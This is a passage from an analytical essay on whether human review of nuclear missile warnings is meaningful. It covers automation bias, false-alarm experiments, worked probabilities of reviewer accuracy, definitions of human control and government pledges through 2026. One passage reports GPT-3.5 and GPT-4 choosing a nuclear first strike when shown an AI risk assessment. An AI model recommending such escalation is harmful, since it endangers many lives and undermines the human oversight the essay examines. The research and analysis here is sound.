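When the equipment is wrong, as it was in the Tornado case, an independent source of information can expose the error. The officers of November 1979 and June 1980 had one in their direct sensor feeds. The battery that shot down the Tornado and the crew in Tehran were largely cut off from theirs. But another sensor would probably not have helped Vincennes, because its officers didn't look at the accurate data they already had. For the same reason, the two-sensor check in nuclear warning would not stop someone from misreporting good data on a conference call.

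### What carries over to nuclear warning

These decision times overlap with those estimated for a president. Rogers had nearly four minutes from the first report, which is within the published range for a president and longer than the lowest estimates. The Patriot crew had one minute, and a president could have about as little after radar confirmed a submarine attack.

A ship's captain or a battery crew may fire in self-defence, but only the President can order an American nuclear launch. This restriction should prevent an error like the one in Tehran, where a single operator fired without permission. It would help less against an error like the one on Vincennes, because a president would rely on spoken reports from trusted people, much as Rogers and his admiral did.

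The consequences of waiting also differ. Rogers could have lost his ship by waiting, but a president who waits still has the submarines to retaliate with. Crowe's argument for acting before the proof arrives is therefore much weaker in the nuclear case.

The crews who fired were all in or near combat, or expecting an attack, so the shootdowns are a better guide to a nuclear false alarm during a crisis than to one in peacetime. We can't calculate a failure rate from them, because investigators study the shots that crews fired and rarely the ones they held back. For example, the day before the Vincennes crew fired, the crew of another American cruiser near the same strait warned off two Iranian aircraft without shooting.

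The closest parallel may be between the order to ready the Patriot launchers and the bomber alerts of June 1980. The officer in 2003 also thought getting ready was separate from firing.

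## Do operators defer to automated warnings or learn to ignore them?

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado accepted a wrong classification from their computer, while NORAD's officers dismissed more than 250 possible threats in 1983 alone. Researchers have produced both behaviours in the laboratory. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's advice, or to miss a problem it doesn't report, even when other available evidence shows the system is wrong. The cry-wolf effect is a slower or weaker response to alarms after many false ones. In a missile-warning centre, automation bias could lead a crew to endorse a false alarm, and the cry-wolf effect could lead them to dismiss a warning of a real attack.

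Deferring to a machine is often right. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, notes that US Navy pilots must keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from a carrier, because the flight computer sets the angle more safely than they can. Deference becomes a bias when people follow the machine against better evidence, or more often than its accuracy justifies.

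Operators can also trust a warning system when it sounds an alarm but not when it is silent, or the other way round. Researchers call trust in alarms "compliance" and trust in silence "reliance". Compliance should depend on what share of the alarms are true, and reliance on how rarely the system misses something. Engineers set missile-warning satellites to catch every launch, even if that means some false detections, so a sensible operator would trust their silence a great deal and any single alarm much less.

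### Following an aid that is wrong

The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues measured automation bias with a simple flight simulator, in an experiment she describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters had warned the students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

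Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.2 of the same six. Students followed an average of 3.9 of the aid's six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the screen. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

These students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who guessed a higher failure rate made somewhat fewer errors, but errors were more closely linked to the beliefs that the aid made the student more accurate and that it had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges. People can apparently know that a system makes mistakes and still leave the checking to it.

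The aid also improved overall performance. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. In missile warning, however, the cases where the machine is wrong matter most, because every attack warning so far has been false.

Some of the errors may reflect a lack of time rather than misplaced trust. A gauge stayed in its danger zone for only ten seconds, and the joystick needed constant attention.

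### When alarms are often false

Skitka's aid was nearly always right, but people change how often they respond when alarms are less reliable. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90% of participants responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% responded to all of the alarms or to none.

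Probability matching sounds reasonable, but it is a poor strategy for anyone who can't tell the true alarms from the false ones. Suppose 60% of alarms are true and a participant responds to a random 60% of them. The participant is right after responding to a true alarm or ignoring a false one:

chance of being right = 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

Responding to every alarm would be right 60% of the time, and the only way to do better is to look at other evidence. If one serious missile alarm in 2,700 were real, as in the earlier calculation for calm times, a crew that responded only as often as alarms were real would dismiss almost all of them.

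Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, studied people who could check the alarm themselves. Thirty-two students did a joystick task while watching a gauge that the researchers had made hard to read. In each 30-second trial, they had to press a key if the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half the trials. Three of the four groups had an aid that announced failures aloud, and the researchers told them which kind of mistake to expect from it. The last column gives d′, a standard measure of how well people separate real failures from harmless readings. A higher d′ is better, and zero means guessing.

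| Aid | Real failures announced | False alarms | Response time | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.91 s | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 40 | 0 | 0.37 s | 2.61 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 | 1.69 s | 2.04 |

Students who had heard many false alarms took four times as long to respond to a real alarm as students with a perfect aid, and they did worse than students with no aid. The response times are for failures that the aid announced or, in the group without an aid, for the corresponding trials.

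But they didn't ignore the alarms. They responded to 93% of the true ones and 35% of the false ones, so they must have been checking the gauge before they decided, if slowly and imperfectly. A missile-warning crew that treated every alarm this way would be doing its job, and an extra second wouldn't matter. Checking a missile warning against radar, though, can take minutes.

False alarms also made the students trust the aid less when it was silent. In the quiet stretches before any alarm, students with the false-alarm-prone aid did worse at the joystick task than students with no aid, apparently because they were still watching the gauge, even though this aid never missed a failure. Misses did less harm, since students with the miss-prone aid still responded to its alarms immediately. Each group had only eight students, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. The cause is also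 unclear. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* that false alarms might have more effect than misses because they change people's trust or simply because people notice them more easily.

### Missing what almost never happens

A real failure occurred in half of Dixon and colleagues' trials, but a missile-warning officer may go a whole career without seeing a real attack. The nearest laboratory comparison is searching images for rare targets, such as a weapon in an X-ray of luggage. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners also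 miss more targets when targets are rare.

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Wolfe's group suggested that when targets are rare, people become more willing to answer that nothing is there. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* argues instead that their attention drifts. If Wolfe's group is right, part of the effect follows from Bayes' rule, because an ambiguous shape in a suitcase is less likely to be a weapon when weapons are rare. The same caution would protect a missile-warning crew against false alarms, but wandering attention would not.

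The comparison with missile warning is loose, because the early-warning system does the searching and alerts the crew. A bored crew is still unlikely to overlook 200 missiles on a display. The rarity of real attacks probably matters more when the evidence is faint or incomplete, such as a single ambiguous radar track that an officer could reasonably attribute to a fault.

### What a deadline changes

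In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) asked participants to find targets in a simulated drone mission with an automated aid. Participants under time pressure depended on the aid more than those with time to evaluate its recommendations. Their greater dependence improved results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it wasn't.

Rieger and Manzey (2020) found that time pressure didn't improve overall performance in either of two experiments. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray image of luggage, with a very reliable automated aid, an unreliable one or none. Those working with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

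But the effect of a shorter deadline depended on when participants saw the advice. When they saw it before inspecting the image, the shorter deadline hurt their performance as much as it did without the aid. When they inspected the image first, the shorter deadline did no measurable harm. A missile-warning operator is usually in the less favourable position, because the alarm comes before the operator has looked at the evidence.

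Those two experiments gave people seconds rather than minutes. Neither was about war, and the abstracts don't mention military participants. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 active-duty US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. The aviators managed four simulated cockpit tasks at once in trials of about five minutes. They could switch on automation for any task, and a prompt suggested doing so when their performance slipped.

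The aviators accepted these prompts more often when their workload was high. But they used the automation about equally whether it was 70% or 90% accurate, and their stated trust in it did not predict how much they used it. Accepting a prompt to hand over a task is different from believing an alarm, and five minutes may be too short to notice a difference in accuracy. Still, experienced military personnel may rely on automation because they are busy rather than because they have judged it reliable.

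If a deadline makes people depend on a machine, they will tend to accept whatever answer it gives, including that nothing is wrong. On 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed 200 missiles while the sensor readings showed none. It isn't obvious which of the two a more hurried officer would have followed.

### Do expertise and teammates protect people?

Skitka ran a second experiment with 144 students, some working alone and others in pairs. The pairs missed as many unannounced events as the individuals, and both followed about three of the aid's six wrong instructions. Telling students to verify the aid's instructions made no difference either, but explaining automation bias to them reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed.

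This was a weak form of teamwork, because only one student in each pair could press the buttons and the other had multiplication problems to work through as well as the monitoring. But members of real crews have other work too, and Skitka reports that automation bias also persisted in a parallel study of pilots working in pairs. Wolfe's group had a similar result with rare targets. Detection didn't increase when two people searched together or when people were forced to respond more slowly, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

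In a 2010 research review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues likewise found that radiologists at every level of experience read mammograms less accurately when a decision-support system gave them wrong recommendations, although the less experienced were more likely to follow the advice.

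Skitka's pairs also shared one screen and one aid, so the second person could notice a mistake the first had missed but had no new evidence. The command posts of June 1980 had separate displays. The research gives little reason to expect much from a second person at the same console, but it didn't cover a second command post with its own sensor feed.

### Experiments on military decisions

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft, partly or fully obscured in a picture, belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation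 was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested and trained or still in training.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate background, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. Participants switched more often when the task was harder and less often if they had done well during practice.

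The 23% includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with the participant, so people probably switched more often than that when the adviser disagreed. The advice was sometimes right, so a better test of judgement is how often switching corrected an error. Among people who had done badly during practice and knew little about AI, only about half the switches after AI advice corrected an error, and the rest introduced one. Among those who had done badly but knew the most about AI, nearly 70% corrected an error.

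Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public can stand in for military personnel on this task, since fairly junior personnel would do it and there is no reason to expect them to do it differently from the public. The practice rounds make this hard to accept. Participants had clear pictures and no time limit, yet they correctly identified an average of only 2.65 out of five aircraft, barely better than tossing a coin. People who can't do a task have good reason to take advice, whereas trained operators should have more knowledge to weigh against the machine's answer.

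A much smaller survey experiment, for an undergraduate thesis, put 113 people in a position closer to Petrov's. Each participant considered five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. Each crisis had 25 warning indicators and a time limit of one minute and 45 seconds. Participants estimated the chance of a North Korean launch and decided whether to launch a nuclear strike first. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment, supposedly produced by an AI system from the same indicators. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched.

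In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the AI assessment gave a 67% chance of a North Korean launch and recommended striking first.

| Group | Share who launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI assessment | 8.8% |
| AI assessment, reliable in the first four crises | 31.4% |
| AI assessment, clearly wrong in one earlier crisis | 9.1% |

The AI assessment contained no evidence that participants couldn't see for themselves, yet more than three times as many people launched when they had it. The effect disappeared among participants who had seen the system fail once. The thesis also reports results from the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, each given the survey ten times in each condition. Neither launched in the fifth crisis without the AI assessment, but with a reliable one GPT-3.5 launched nine times and GPT-4 four times. Both models are long out of date.

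The human result depends on very few people, since the percentages work out to three, 11 and four launches among 113 participants. No group received the same advice from a human expert, so participants may have been deferring to a confident adviser rather than to a machine. Most had no relevant expertise, and their choices had no real consequences. Petrov's task was also different, since he had to judge whether a reported attack was real and had no authority to launch. The experiment does show that people who have read mild evidence can still act on an alarming summary of it.

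### What would a missile-warning crew do?

Together, the experiments suggest that the same crew could dismiss a real warning in quiet times, when nearly every alarm is false, and believe a false one in a crisis, when they expect an attack and have little time to check.

Bliss and colleagues found that participants responded to alarms according to how often they expected them to be true, which connects the two predictions. If officers came to believe that an attack was likely, they would start accepting warnings they had always dismissed, even if the equipment had not changed.

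Under Bayes' rule, people should shift in the same direction, so the shift is a mistake only if they go too far or rely on expectation instead of looking at the evidence.

The prediction for quiet times has more support. Several experiments have found slower or weaker responses after false alarms, and the effect of rarity extends to working professionals. NORAD's conference figures for 1977 to 1983 are also consistent with the prediction, although a change of practice could explain them too.

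But parts of the job work against dismissing warnings. Rules can require crews to respond whatever they believe, as they did for the bomber crews in June 1980. They can also treat missing a missile as a worse mistake than making a false report, as the regional warning branch's rules do. Crews presumably also see far more attacks in exercises than in real life, which may keep them readier to believe that one is real.

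The evidence on how operators respond in a crisis is weaker. Rice and colleagues found that time pressure made people depend more on the automated aid, but their participants were looking for targets in a simulation, not deciding whether a war had begun. The Petrov-like experiment gave everyone the same time limit, so it can't show how the deadline affected their decisions. The air-defence shootdowns suggest that operators tend to accept warnings, but they are not a representative sample.

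There are also reasons to expect more scepticism. Horowitz and Kahn cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. In that research, people became more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rose. Petrov doubted his computer in a tense year, with only minutes to decide. None of the experiments described here gave people a long run of false alarms and then put them in a crisis with a deadline, so they can't show whether scepticism learned in quiet times would survive a crisis.

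Experiments on students are probably a better guide to how warning crews behave than to how national leaders do. Pilots and radiologists show the same general tendencies as students, so training is unlikely to remove them altogether. Kahn argues that a human in the loop can create a false sense of security, but also that militaries can test and train their users more thoroughly than civilian organisations can. A well-run warning centre might therefore do much better than students who have had only a few practice trials. The experiments are more useful for predicting which mistakes crews will tend to make than how often they will make them.

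None of these experiments tested presidents or their senior advisers. A president doesn't work with the warning system every day and has few chances to see it fail. In the Petrov-like experiment, people who had never seen the AI system fail launched most often.

A president would also hear the warning from a person. Horowitz and Kahn's participants were somewhat more likely to change their answers in response to a well-trained human analyst than to a well-tested AI system, so a leader might find a false alarm harder to question once a senior officer has endorsed it.

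## When does a human in the loop stop being meaningful?

The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* says that in 2012 the US Defense Department defined a weapon with a human in the loop as one that needs an operator to select and authorise its targets. A human "on the loop", as in Patriot's automatic mode, can stop an automated action but doesn't have to approve it. Under the 2012 definition, an operator who approved every target without looking at the screen would still count as in the loop.

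Meaningful review has to respond differently to true and false warnings and be able to stop the action. That requires four things:

1. Evidence: the reviewer can see something relevant that doesn't come from the machine's conclusion.
2. Time: the reviewer has long enough to use that evidence.
3. Refusal: the reviewer may say no, or wait, without the system going ahead anyway.
4. Accuracy: the reviewer does refuse false warnings more often than true ones.

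Any of these can be missing even when a person is in the loop. The admiral who allowed the USS Vincennes to fire lacked independent evidence, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked time. In the second Patriot shootdown, the officer had approved only readying the launcher, which then fired automatically.

Accuracy can fail even when the other three conditions hold. Captain Rogers had nearly four minutes to decide, he was free to hold fire, and his crew's consoles showed the correct altitude, but he still shot down the airliner.

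An inspector could check the first three conditions in peacetime by looking at the screens, the timetable and the rules. Measuring accuracy requires testing reviewers on both true and false warnings and counting how many they judge correctly.

### How much an endorsement proves

Take the serious alarm in a crisis week, which the earlier calculation made about 16% likely to be real. In 1,000 alarms of this kind, about 164 would be real and 836 false. A careful reviewer who endorses 95% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones would endorse 156 real alarms and 42 false ones:

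chance that an endorsed alarm is real = 156 ÷ (156 + 42) = about 79%

A rushed reviewer who endorses 90% of the real ones and 80% of the false ones would endorse 148 real alarms and 669 false ones:

chance that an endorsed alarm is real = 148 ÷ (148 + 669) = about 18%

The table adds three reviewers who pay no attention to the evidence.

| Reviewer | Chance of attack after a yes | Chance of attack after a no | False alarms stopped, of 836 | Real warnings refused, of 164 |
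|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 79% | 1% | 794 | 8 |
| Rushed | 18% | 9% | 167 | 16 |
| Refuses one in five at random | 16% | 16% | 167 | 33 |
| Approves everything | 16% | – | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses everything | – | 16% | 836 | 164 |

A president who hears that the commander has confirmed the attack can't tell whether the chance that it is real is 79% or 18%. Exercises might not reveal the difference either. If every exercise simulated a real attack, the careful reviewer would score 95% and the rushed one 90%, because the two differ mainly in how often they confirm false alarms.

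Nobody has published these two rates for missile-warning officers. For a rough comparison, students in Dixon's experiment who worked with an aid prone to false alarms responded to 93% of true alarms and 35% of false ones. An endorsement from a reviewer like that would raise the probability from 16% to about 34%, which is closer to the rushed reviewer's result than to the careful one's. The students had far less training than a warning crew, but they had a gauge to check and no reason to fear for their lives.

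### Why a reviewer who sees only the conclusion adds little

Suppose the reviewer's screen shows only the word "attack", whether the warning is true or false. The reviewer's answer can then depend only on what he or she already believed, so the reviewer will endorse true and false warnings at the same rate. By Bayes' rule, the endorsement doesn't change the probability that the warning is true.

The reviewer's prior knowledge can still be useful. If the other country's leaders are abroad with their families, the reviewer has good reason to doubt an attack. But the 16% is based on the estimate that an attack was 1% likely that week, which already accounts for the political situation. A reviewer who approves the alarm because tensions are high is counting the same fact twice.

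A more detailed display gives the reviewer more chances to notice signs of a false warning, such as the erratic missile counts of June 1980 or the five missiles that Petrov thought too few for a real attack. If a false warning looks realistic, the reviewer needs evidence from outside the warning system to recognize it.

The same reasoning applies when one person reviews another's judgment. If a second careful reviewer with separate evidence also endorses the alarm, the chance of a real attack rises from 79% to nearly 99%. If the second reviewer knows only that the first one said yes, their approval leaves the chance at 79%.

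### How the operator, the commander and the President do on the test

The console operator only partly meets the evidence condition, because the signal available to inspect is usually the one that set off the warning. In an ICBM attack, three minutes is also too short to wait for the northern radars. The operator's power to refuse is weak too, because another command post may pass on the same satellite data, and the operator may expect more trouble for missing a missile than for raising a false alarm.

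The commander who assesses the threat does best of the three. This commander can compare several kinds of sensor and has the power to end a false alarm. The officers' peacetime failure rate was at most about 0.3% in the 1977–83 record, much lower than the careful reviewer's 5%. The commander's failure rate for real attacks is unknown.

The commander is in a worse position in a crisis, because under the NORAD practice Blair described, an expectation of attack could substitute for a second sensor. The commander's refusal also had limited effect on 3 June 1980, when SAC's alert continued for 18 minutes after NORAD judged the information false.

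The President has the greatest freedom to refuse but the least evidence. American presidents have sole authority to order a nuclear strike, so they need no agreement from Congress or their military advisers, and they can refuse a launch that every adviser recommends. But if the President believes a false warning, nobody further down the chain is supposed to review it again, because the later checks cover only whether the order is authentic. Officers must refuse an unlawful order, but an order to retaliate would hardly look unlawful to someone who had heard the same warning.

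Some countries give the decision to a group. In India, only a political council can authorise nuclear use, and a separate executive council gives it information (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*). A council makes refusal more likely, but if all its members hear the same briefing, they are still reviewing one piece of evidence.

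The way officers frame the briefing can narrow the President's review further. If the call moves quickly to the options for retaliation, the President is choosing a response to an attack that the briefers have already decided is real. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes a similar problem with AI systems that support intelligence and surveillance, which can narrow the options before a person begins to review them. Human staff can also narrow the President's options by preparing a list of strikes.

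Chambers and colleagues would reply that a president can always wait. Formally, they are right, and this matters more than critics of the system usually acknowledge. Waiting can also provide the evidence the president lacks, because radar data will arrive and, after half an hour, it will be clear whether warheads have exploded.

A president can choose to wait only if he or she believes waiting is a real option, and the pressure on the call can make it sound like a decision to lose the silo missiles. Briefers could help by presenting waiting as one of the options and saying which forces would remain afterwards. Otherwise, the President is free to refuse to launch but has heard only the case for launching.

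### How the test compares with other definitions

Most thinking about this problem comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It argued that a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. In a later paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes called for predictable technology, accurate information for the user, the chance to intervene in time, and someone to hold accountable.

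*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, 2015) proposed three requirements: operators should make informed, conscious decisions; they should know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether an attack is lawful; and the weapon should be properly tested and its operators properly trained. The first two correspond roughly to evidence, and the third is a way of achieving accuracy. But a tested weapon with trained operators can still have a poor reviewer, as the Patriot and Vincennes cases show, so measuring the reviewer's answers directly is safer.

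In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven instead proposed two conditions. "Tracking" requires the whole system, including the people in it, to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts of the situation. "Tracing" requires at least one person who designed or used the system to understand what it can do and to accept moral responsibility for it. The accuracy condition is a narrow form of tracking in which the system has to respond to only one fact, whether an attack is under way.

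On their account, engineers who choose a good threshold might exercise more control than an operator who approves whatever appears on the console. Annett and Giordano similarly define meaningful involvement as the ability to "understand, allow, challenge, and/or override" a system's outputs, either at the point of decision or through authority over the system's design.

Designers have a lot of influence over the number of false alarms, but they can only allow for errors they have thought of. The designers of the Thule radar, for example, had not thought of radar echoes from the moon. Someone still has to catch the errors nobody predicted, and in a missile-warning system they have only minutes to do it.

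### Is a nominal reviewer better than none?

A reviewer who fails most of the test might still be worth having. Even the rushed reviewer stops one false alarm in five. Rejecting a real warning is also less disastrous than it sounds, because the submarines can still retaliate. A reviewer who sometimes rejects warnings for poor reasons may therefore do more good than harm.

Delay also helps, because on the curve that Barrett and colleagues assumed, officers would resolve about a quarter of the remaining alarms with each extra minute. A reviewer who took a minute to find the right code card would provide that benefit without judging the warning.

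The remaining argument is accountability. Kahn points out that people remain responsible for autonomous systems, and expects militaries to assign responsibility for accidents involving these systems much as they do when ships run aground. Holding people accountable after a nuclear war would do little good, so the value of accountability here must be in making officials more careful beforehand.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that the human nearest to an automated system often takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. She compared this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Petrov and the operator who shot down Flight 752 may both be examples. If officials can expect the operator to take the blame, they have less reason to fix the system.

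In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies calling for human oversight of algorithms in government and found that people were mostly unable to perform that oversight as intended. The policies still made it easier to adopt flawed algorithms, because officials could point to the human check. Green wanted agencies to show evidence that the oversight works before relying on it.

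Whether nominal review is worthwhile depends on what would happen without it. If the alternative is a machine that launches by itself, almost any human reviewer is an improvement. But if officials keep a short deadline or an unreliable sensor because they trust the reviewer, the review may leave them worse off. If they assume the reviewer passes 5% of false alarms and the true figure is 80%, 16 times as many will get through as they expect. The American situation seems closer to this second case, since nobody in Washington is proposing an automatic launch, and officials cite the human reviewers when they defend the system.

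### What governments have promised

The broadest American promise came in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the Biden administration committed to keeping a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the President's decisions to start or end nuclear use. The word "informing" should extend the promise to the warning as well as the launch. In May 2026 the Trump administration reaffirmed the policy, promising a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing those decisions, but it left out "all actions critical to". The change may have been made only for brevity, but a single person somewhere in the warning chain would arguably satisfy the new wording.

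Congress wrote a narrower version into law in the *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, which states that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in executing the President's decisions on nuclear weapons. That protects the steps after the decision. The same section supports using AI to strengthen early-warning networks, provided it doesn't put critical forces at risk.

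A Senate committee went further in June 2026. Its draft defence act would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). For autonomous weapons and other military AI, it would require a way to intervene, adequate monitoring data for the people in control, realistic testing, and a record of failures and near misses. These rules come closest to the four conditions, if they apply to warning systems. But the office responsible for the testing faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. By mid-October the full House had passed its own version of the act and the Senate's had passed in committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026).

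In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to a White House statement quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). Two months earlier, China had refused to sign a broader pledge at a summit on military AI in Seoul. The pledge covered all actions concerning nuclear use, and 60 of the 100 countries present adopted it, according to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment*. The Biden–Xi statement was therefore a real diplomatic step, but it covered only the final decision. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said neither country had seemed about to hand that decision to AI, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

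The accounts of the Trump–Xi talks of 19 November 2026 are harder to interpret. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI, or "super intelligence", is the administration's term for AI). He added that SI should not be autonomous for major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Taken literally, his first statement means that the machine makes the decision and a human is involved in some unspecified way.

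China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Its article, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no agreement on military or nuclear decisions. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Xinhua's list of outcomes from the leaders' September summit (*China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026) includes a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but does not mention human control.

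States at the United Nations have discussed human control mainly for conventional weapons. In 2023 a General Assembly committee passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to five. Breaking Defense reported that the United States voted for it, Russia voted against and China abstained. China counts a weapon as autonomous only if it has no human oversight and nobody can shut it off, so by that definition a weapon with a stop button that no one had time to press would not be autonomous. The UN secretary-general wrote in a 2024 report on states' views, summarised by Su and colleagues, that people need enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, and must be able to exercise judgement and interrupt the system. In 2025 the Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, though such resolutions do not bind states.

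The table compares these commitments with the four conditions.

| Commitment | Evidence | Time | Refusal | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US posture review, 2022 | No | No | Yes, for warning and launch | No |
| US law (section 1638) | No | No | Launch only | No |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | No | No | Launch only | No |
| UN secretary-general's report, 2024 (conventional weapons) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
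| US Senate committee draft, 2026 | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| Trump–Xi talks, 2026 (Bessent's account) | No | No | Major military actions | No |

"Yes" under refusal means only that the machine is not allowed to act without a person's approval. None of the commitments guarantees that person a minimum number of minutes to decide, or protects them from pressure to approve if they want to wait.

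Other nuclear states have made similar but even more general promises. Britain promises "human political control" of its weapons at all times, and India says nuclear decisions will remain under human control. Russia says human judgement plays a decisive role, but it opposes putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because the term has no clear legal definition. Russia may have its own reasons for avoiding limits, but it is right that nobody has agreed on a definition. According to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear states are not even discussing how to put the principle into practice.

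Some officials from countries without nuclear weapons dislike the principle for another reason. Su and colleagues report that these officials worry a promise of human control could make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Their worry resembles Green's, except that the promise would make the weapons seem acceptable as well as the software. The United States dropped the principle from an updated version of its 2023 declaration on military AI when it sought other countries' support.

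Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, suggest that nuclear-armed states could set a limit on the risk of accidental launch, such as one in 10 million a year. Regulators of nuclear power stations do this for serious releases of radiation. They estimate how often one would occur and require the figure to stay below a set level, whatever safety equipment the operator chooses. For accidental launch, analysts would estimate the chance that a false warning gets past each safeguard, including the human reviewer, and the system as a whole would have to meet the limit.

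This would force governments to quantify the reviewer's reliability, which no existing promise does. The figure would be hard to prove. At the 1979–80 rate of about 2.7 serious false alarms a year, the remaining safeguards together would have to fail no more than once in about 27 million alarms. No series of exercises could demonstrate that, and analysts would have to assume that the safeguards fail independently of one another. Saltini and Pan accept that governments may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, but argue that trying would still be worthwhile because it would show that a promise to keep a human in the loop doesn't establish that the risk is low.

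## Does AI in the warning system help reviewers or weaken them?

Governments have mostly promised that a person will decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. AI is more likely to affect that decision earlier, when software selects, combines or summarises the evidence people review.

The term covers software that works, and fails, in different ways. Rule-based automation follows instructions that engineers wrote out, such as issuing a warning after 11 detections in five minutes. Warning systems have used it from the start. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, traces it to the radar computers of the 1950s, and notes that by the 1970s software could already recognise the infrared signature of a missile's engine. (Peter Hays is a former Pentagon space adviser, not the Hayes who analysed STRATCOM's rulebook.)

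Machine learning derives its own rule from many examples. It can pick up patterns that no engineer would think to write down, but people usually can't read the rule to see what it leaves out. Language models, the machine-learning systems behind chatbots, read and write text, so they are more likely to summarise intelligence reports than to process radar echoes. They sometimes produce claims that none of their sources contain.

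### What exists in late 2026

The United States already has rule-based automation throughout its warning system and is now replacing some of the hardware. Albon (2026), in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, reports that the Space Force retired the last two satellites of a 1970s-era design as it prepared to field a new warning network.

Machine learning is at an earlier stage. Agahi (2026) reports in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force in 2024 to identify missiles by their speed, shape and altitude. Hays adds that the Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms for picking out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings.

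The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, has a more ambitious project that was still at the request-for-proposals stage in September 2026. It wants software that combines video, satellite images, radar data and classified reports into "confidence-scored alerts" about space and missile threats. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that the software should produce results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. The alerts could go to an analyst, to a person supervising an automated process, or straight into an automated workflow, so the same product could support a human reviewer or operate without one.

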